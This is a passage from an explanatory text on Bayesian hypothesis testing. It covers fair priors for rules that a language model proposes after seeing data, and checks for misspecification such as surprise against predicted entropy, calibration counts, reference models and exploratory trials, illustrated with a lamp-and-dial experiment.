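A candidate written after the data arrive also needs a fair prior. Suppose a language model is given the results of ten tosses of a fair coin and proposes a rule that produces exactly that sequence. The rule gives the data a probability of 1, while the fair coin gives them 1/1,024. If the program starts the two at even odds, the rule's posterior probability is 99.9%. But there were 1,024 possible rules of this kind, one for each sequence, and the language model produced this one because it had the results. Dividing the rule's half of the prior equally among all 1,024 removes the advantage. In practice nobody can count everything a language model might have proposed, so it is safer to judge a new hypothesis mainly by data collected after it was written.

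### Noticing that every candidate is failing

An agent can't tell from the models' probabilities that the right model is missing, because those probabilities always add up to one. It can't tell from a low expected information gain either, since the gain falls towards zero whether the agent has settled on a right model or a wrong one. It has to compare its predictions with the actual results.

One check compares a model's average surprise, −log p(y), with the entropy it predicted. If the model is right, the two should be close. With the dial on high, the rising model predicts a 90% chance of light and an average surprise of 0.469 bits. If the lamp lit only 70% of the time, the average surprise would be 1.10 bits, and about 20 tests would usually show the difference clearly.

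This check fails in the middle position. Both models give each result there a probability of 50%, so every result has a surprise of 1 bit, even if the lamp lights a hundred times in a row. The agent also needs to check calibration by counting how often the lamp lights when the agent predicts a 50% chance. If the lamp lit ten times out of ten, that would be a clear warning. Sloman and colleagues recommend formal tests for misspecification, which compare a model's assumptions with the data in more general ways.

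Another option is to keep a flexible reference model that the agent doesn't necessarily believe, such as a table with a separate unknown probability for each position of the dial. If this model starts to fit the data better than every serious candidate, something is missing from the list. This works only if the agent has collected the right data. Suppose the lamp lit in one of ten tests on low and nine of ten on high. The data then favor the rising model over the table by 18 to 1, because the rising model's fixed probabilities match these results, while the table's have to be estimated. After ten more tests in the middle, all lit, the data favor the table by 5 to 1.

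All these checks therefore depend on running some tests that are expected to be uninformative under the candidate models. Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory trials for this reason. If the agent tried a random position in one test out of five, it would need 150 tests on average to get ten results from the middle. Trying every neglected position a few times before accepting a model would take far fewer tests when there are only three positions, but not when there are thousands.

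The agent should also keep checking after it commits to a rule. The three-ball agent that settled on a wrong rule at trial six had the right one among its candidates. If an answer that its chosen rule marked as correct had later turned out to be wrong, that would have been strong evidence against the rule and a reason to reconsider the choice.
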